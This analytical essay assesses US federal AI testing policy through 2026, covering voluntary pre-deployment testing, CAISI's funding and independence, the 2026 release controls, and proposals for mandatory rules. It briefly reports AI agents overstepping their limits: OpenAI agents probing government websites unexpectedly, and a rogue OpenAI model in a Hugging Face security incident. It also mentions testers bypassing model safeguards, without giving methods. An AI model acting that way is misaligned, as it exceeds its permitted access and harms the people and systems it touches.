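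In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make the body permanent by putting it into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The unanimous vote suggests that by then few committee members of either party thought voluntary testing was holding AI back.

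Later that year the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The change seems to have been almost entirely one of wording, since the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same three examples of risk.

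### Did testing delay any model?

The accelerationist critics offered little evidence that safety policy had slowed AI down. Cruz and Andreessen objected in July 2024, months before the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint test. Vance and Lutnick spoke later, but neither named a model that testing had delayed.

This does not prove that no delay occurred. A voluntary test can delay a release if the company chooses to wait for the results, but only if testing and any resulting repairs take longer than the company's other preparations. Suppose a company needs six weeks to prepare its servers and documentation, and government testers need four. If they work at the same time, the test adds no delay. If the testers find a weakness that takes three weeks to repair, the model comes out a week late, and the company would have to decide whether to attribute that week to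 the testing or to the weakness. To show that the institute had delayed a model, a critic would need the planned release date and a reason for the change. Companies seldom publish either, so a short delay could easily go unnoticed.

A short delay matters more when models go out of date quickly. By the electric car arithmetic, a four-week delay to a model that would otherwise sell for six months uses up about 15 percent of its selling period. To make up for that, the safety test would have to attract about 15 percent of potential buyers, which would be hard because few buyers will hear about it. The actual loss is probably smaller, since customers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

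The critics also have a fair point about China. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST reported CAISI's assessment of it afterwards. Testing after release cannot delay a Chinese model, so any delay from pre-deployment testing falls on the companies that cooperate, which are mostly American.

The clear delays of 2026 had other causes. In June the White House asked OpenAI to postpone the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a federal directive had made Anthropic suspend access to two models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks objected that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The delays show that a government can slow AI companies in the name of security, as the critics feared, but this one did so by intervening directly, under a president who had campaigned against Biden's order.

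Developers have also slowed themselves down. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to a report linked in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). OpenAI's pause somewhat supports Kelly's claim that accidents can block innovation. It would also support the case for government testing if a test could have caught the behaviour beforehand, but that is far from certain.

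### Does adoption depend on trust?

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them seem not to like it much. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the "SI" label as part of an effort to change the story about the technology. If distrust reliably kept people away, AI's bad reputation should have made it hard to attract so many users. This counts against a strong version of Raimondo's claim, that people will not adopt AI until they trust it.

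It counts less against the weaker claim that greater trust might lead people to use AI for more important work, even if the number of users hardly changed. Someone may ask a chatbot for recipes without trusting it with medical records, and a hospital has more to lose than an individual user. In *America can't win the AI race if the rollout lacks public support*, Nur Laiq argued for a year-long national dialogue on AI that would feed into legislation. Laiq shares Raimondo's premise that public support matters, but would seek it through political participation rather than laboratory tests.

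A survey of small businesses gives some more direct evidence about what holds adoption back. In the survey, by the Bipartisan Policy Center and the polling company Morning Consult, 52 percent cited issues such as data privacy as barriers to adopting AI, and 50 percent cited uncertainty over regulation, according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee. (The document dates the survey to both December 2023 and December 2024.) The privacy figure supports the idea that worries reduce adoption, but testing whether AI helps with biological weapons does not protect a shop's customer records. Raimondo could argue that clear standards would remove the uncertainty over regulation, and Sacks could argue that a firm promise of no new rules would remove it just as well. The survey also doesn't show how many of these businesses would have adopted AI without the barrier they cited.

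Surveys that find more AI use among people who trust AI would not show that trust leads to use either. People may come to trust a tool because they have used it and it worked. Something else, such as a person's job, may also affect both. Suppose that half of 1,000 workers have office jobs, and that 70 percent of this half trust AI and 80 percent use it. In the other half, 30 percent trust it and 20 percent use it. Suppose also that within each group, trust makes no difference to use. A survey of all 1,000 would still find that 62 percent of those who trust AI use it, against 38 percent of those who don't. In this example, the whole gap comes from their jobs, so raising trust would not increase use.

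Even if trust increases use, that trust might come from a model's brand, a colleague's recommendation or people's own experience rather than from government testing. None of the evidence above isolates the effect of government testing on trust or use. An experiment could do so by offering the same product to three randomly chosen groups of buyers and telling one that a government laboratory had tested it, another that only the company had, and the third nothing. The researchers would have to measure purchases or use over several months, because buyers might say that a test reassures them without buying or using the product more. They should also include a fourth group that learns of a bad result, since a real testing programme will produce some.

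The experiment would need roughly 6,500 buyers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if the government's test raised adoption of the product from 20 percent to 22 percent. An increase that small could still be worth a lot of money across a whole industry, but it would not make up for a delay that took up 15 percent of a model's selling period.

Federal purchasing may be the best place to look for the effect. According to NIST, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI when agencies buy it. Here the buyer knows about the test and can act on the result, much like the bank in Allen's example. If agencies with these evaluations adopted AI sooner or used it for more sensitive work than comparable agencies without them, that would be good evidence for this part of Raimondo's argument, at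 least for professional buyers.

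## The objection that voluntary testing is too weak

Other critics shared Raimondo's fears about AI but thought her department had too little power to act on them. Under a voluntary system, a company can decline a test, ignore its result, or release the model before the testers have finished. It has the most reason to do so when it expects a bad result, so the tests could miss the models that most need testing. Most of these critics were discussing the White House commitments or the institute and did not name Raimondo. Several praised the institute while asking for more.

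### Promises and proof

Within days of the July 2023 commitments, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them "a valuable first step" that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). He saw "a gaping hole" in the promise about model weights, the file of numbers that holds a trained model's abilities. Companies had promised to release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, which left the decision with them. Once weights are public, other people can remove the safeguards. Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models appeared a day after Meta released the models. Nobody can recall the copies after a release, so a test helps only if someone acts on the results beforehand.

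His colleague Tim Fist thought the commitments were meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier model. But he wanted a way for companies to prove that they had kept their promises. Later evidence suggests that companies kept them unevenly. EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments* cites research that scored companies on 30 indicators and gave them an average of 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Apple joined a year after the first seven, and a low score may mean that a company didn't disclose its work rather than that it broke a promise. As Fist worried, outsiders with no right to inspect a company cannot tell which.

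Some critics also thought the companies had too much influence over the terms. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies behind the White House commitments wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". The US AISI was open to the same criticism because it took advice from a consortium of 280 organisations, and TechTarget listed Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. But the consortium also included academics and civil society groups, and testers can hardly design good tests without help from the people who build the models. Senator Cruz had much the same suspicion of the companies' influence, but he concluded that the government should keep out, while safety-side critics wanted it to write its own rules.

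### The certification gap

Raimondo's San Francisco speech contains the best argument against her own institute's lack of power. In her prepared text, she wrote that "governments need to know that AI systems are safe" and that a system they could not certify "shouldn't be released". She then conceded that the science was not ready and, two paragraphs later, described the institute as "not a regulator". To enforce her rule, a government needs a safety standard, a test of whether a model meets it, and the power to block the release of models it cannot certify. The US AISI was still working on the tests and had no power to block a release. Taken literally, her rule would have stopped every frontier model, including the one the institute had just tested.

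Better science and more legal power would solve different parts of this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 30 of them and never fails a safe one. Of the 970 models that pass, 20 are still dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the risk from 5 percent to about 2 percent, which is useful but doesn't prove that a model is safe. A better test could catch more of those 20 models, but making the existing test compulsory would not. In a voluntary system, developers decide whether to submit their models and whether to release those that fail. Compulsory testing would ensure that they submitted the other 30 dangerous models, and a power to block releases would keep those 30 off the market.

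Raimondo had already accepted part of this criticism. In May 2024, Ari Shapiro of NPR asked her whether the institute had any power to stop companies from doing things experts considered harmful. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," she replied. Her department was working on the science and on standards "for everybody to comply with", but fines or criminal penalties would require legislation. This is a fair account of the law, since a cabinet secretary cannot create penalties. It also means she regarded voluntary testing as incomplete. In her San Francisco text, two weeks after Trump's election victory, she did not repeat the request to Congress and instead presented testing as a way to avoid burdensome regulation.

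Kelly defended the institute's lack of power as an advantage. She told CSIS in July 2024 that one reason for not being a regulator was that frontier models were "so new and so dynamic that we really need to be nimble". She added that companies had "a real incentive to get this right" and were eager for the government's expertise. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the American and British institutes tested several versions of its defences against misuse before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped it strengthen those defences. This is the company's own account, but a developer might well hesitate to show unfinished defences to an agency that could fine it.

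Kelly's argument explains why a willing company would cooperate, but voluntary testing offers little protection against an unwilling one. The Biden administration had one binding tool, a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Kelly explained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, held that power and had not finished writing the rules. The finished rules would still have required companies only to report their tests, not to pass them. Trump removed the requirement when he revoked the executive order.

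### What the institute tested

Raimondo promised NPR that the government would test "all of the most sophisticated models" before release. Two months later, Kelly told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute. The first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came on 29 August 2024. They gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, called this a significant step but wrote that its effectiveness "remains to be seen".

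Other companies took longer. Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Google and Microsoft reached testing agreements in May 2026, and xAI reached another, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements therefore took two years to come close to the coverage Raimondo had promised, and by then she had been out of office for more than a year.

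NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint American and British test in late 2024, which gives an idea of what the testers could do at the time. The American team set the model 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 13, one fewer than the best older model in the comparison. On biology research questions, it was comparable to the other models and mostly well below human experts, but it sometimes beat the experts when the testers gave it specialist software. Both teams got past its safeguards. The testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

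The institutes gave Anthropic their results before it released the model on 22 October, and published them on 19 November. Anthropic could therefore act on the results before the release, but customers had to wait until four weeks after it to see them. The institutes did not report what, if anything, Anthropic changed in response.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, took this as evidence that a bad test result could have little effect. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the group argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and its successors long delayed. The comparison is a little harsh on Anthropic. Weak safeguards are more dangerous on more capable models, and this model performed close to others already on sale on most of the biology and hacking tests, so holding it back would have removed little risk.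 But this defence weakens as models become more capable, and nobody had decided how capable a model must be before a failed safeguard should stop its release.

The same group, the Center for AI Policy, thought highly of the institute. In *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), it welcomed the San Francisco meeting and praised Raimondo for recognising the dangers, but warned against "blind trust" in AI companies and wanted the US to lead an effort to require better tests. When layoffs threatened the institute in February 2025, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to research AI safety.

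Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose model the institutes had tested, also supported the objection. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said at the San Francisco meeting, because otherwise nothing ensures that companies follow their own safety plans. According to TIME, he added that "we also need to be really careful about how we do it". The law he was asking for would bind both Anthropic and its competitors. A careful company has good reason to want that, since it loses less by waiting if its competitors must wait too.

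### Money and independence

Critics also thought the institute was too small. The Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the US had announced only $10 million, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore. Two years later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the 2026 funding of the institute, by then called CAISI, at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and its British counterpart's at almost six times as much, with more than three times the staff. The safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

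The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but its record suggests that money, staff and influence within government can make voluntary testing considerably better without a new law. This counts against the simplest safety-side objection, that voluntary tests cannot achieve much. It does not answer the stronger one, because the British testers could not have stopped either company from releasing its models.

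Political control of CAISI became a bigger concern in 2026. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A CNN report on KEYT's website said CAISI had roughly 30 staff, who could not attend meetings with other agencies.

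By October the institute was called CAISSI, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. On 8 November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that White House oversight had begun informally. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to a White House office. The institute also had no permanent leader. Some critics feared the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence.

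Both could turn out to be right. The end of publication probably matters more to Raimondo's argument than the new reporting line, because people cannot trust a model because of test results they never see. An independent institute that kept its results secret would have the same problem.

### The release controls of 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that kept pre-deployment testing voluntary. It asked developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Classified tests would determine which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Lawfare reported that the White House had cancelled a signing ceremony after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, and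 that one concern was that voluntary review could become licensing.

The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it built what a compulsory system would need, a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thought the order was too narrow. They wanted the government to also examine biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and models that companies use internally and never release.

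Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The government was worried about ways around the models' safeguards, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the ban, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision.

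According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government allowed a broad release in July. That month CNBC reported that the administration was deciding who could use new frontier models, in a story reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

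In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, a technology policy expert at the left-leaning think tank, called the result licensing in all but name. He argued that companies would treat the export ban as a threat whatever the order said about voluntary participation. Industry executives seemed to agree. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported their view that skipping the review would be risky. In October, when the administration had still not published its framework, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

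These events partly answered the safety-side critics, who had warned that companies could refuse tests. By the summer, the largest companies hardly dared to refuse. But they were compelled by fear of what the government might do next, and that compulsion had large gaps. Ramkumar reported that the framework exempted American models with downloadable weights, the gap Scharre had pointed out three years earlier.

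### Did testing avert heavier control?

Raimondo had predicted that testing would help the industry avoid burdensome regulation. The prediction failed in its simple form. Although the institute existed and leading companies were cooperating with it, the government still forced two models off the market for 19 days.

A more careful version has some support. According to KQ2, the administration resorted to export controls because it had no proper system of oversight. If officials had been used to relying on CAISI's judgement, they might have asked Anthropic for a fix instead of banning its models. Nobody can show this, and a test can also give officials a reason to intervene. In 2024, a model stayed on sale after testers found that people could get round its safeguards, but a similar worry in 2026 led to a ban. The newer models were far better at hacking, so treating them differently may have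 been right, but no published rule set out what would lead to a ban.

Raimondo could also reply, correctly, that Congress has not passed a licensing law, so the kind of regulation she feared has not arrived. That would be little comfort to Anthropic, because under a law companies at least know what they must do and can challenge a decision. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the government's letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on "contested technical facts". Voluntary testing seems most likely to prevent such interventions when officials trust the testers and have agreed in advance what a bad result means, and neither condition was met in June 2026.

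### Proposals for binding rules

Pressure for legislation grew after a rogue OpenAI model was involved in a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Technology companies responded with a new voluntary alliance. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the incident should end the "illusion" that such initiatives can replace government rules. He was criticising an industry scheme, not government testing.

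Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October 2026 under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including those with downloadable weights. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. This was a large shift from the voluntary standards in a bill she had co-sponsored earlier that year. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide saying that enforcement was still undecided but could include civil or criminal penalties. The plan would therefore add the standards and mandatory testing that Raimondo lacked, but Cantwell has not yet said whether a model that fails could go on sale.

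A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, so they could no longer refuse tests. But as Transformer points out, the bill would not make them follow the auditor's advice, so they could still ignore the results.

Amodei went further than either. According to Rozenshtein, he argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

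Amodei's plan comes closest to enforcing Raimondo's statement that an uncertified system "shouldn't be released". Amodei acknowledges that a compulsory wait would delay even models that turn out to be safe. The plan would also make the quality of the tests matter much more. A developer can dispute a voluntary test that wrongly finds a model dangerous and release the model anyway. If a failed test could block release, the same mistake could keep a useful model off the market, so the law would need a quick way to appeal.
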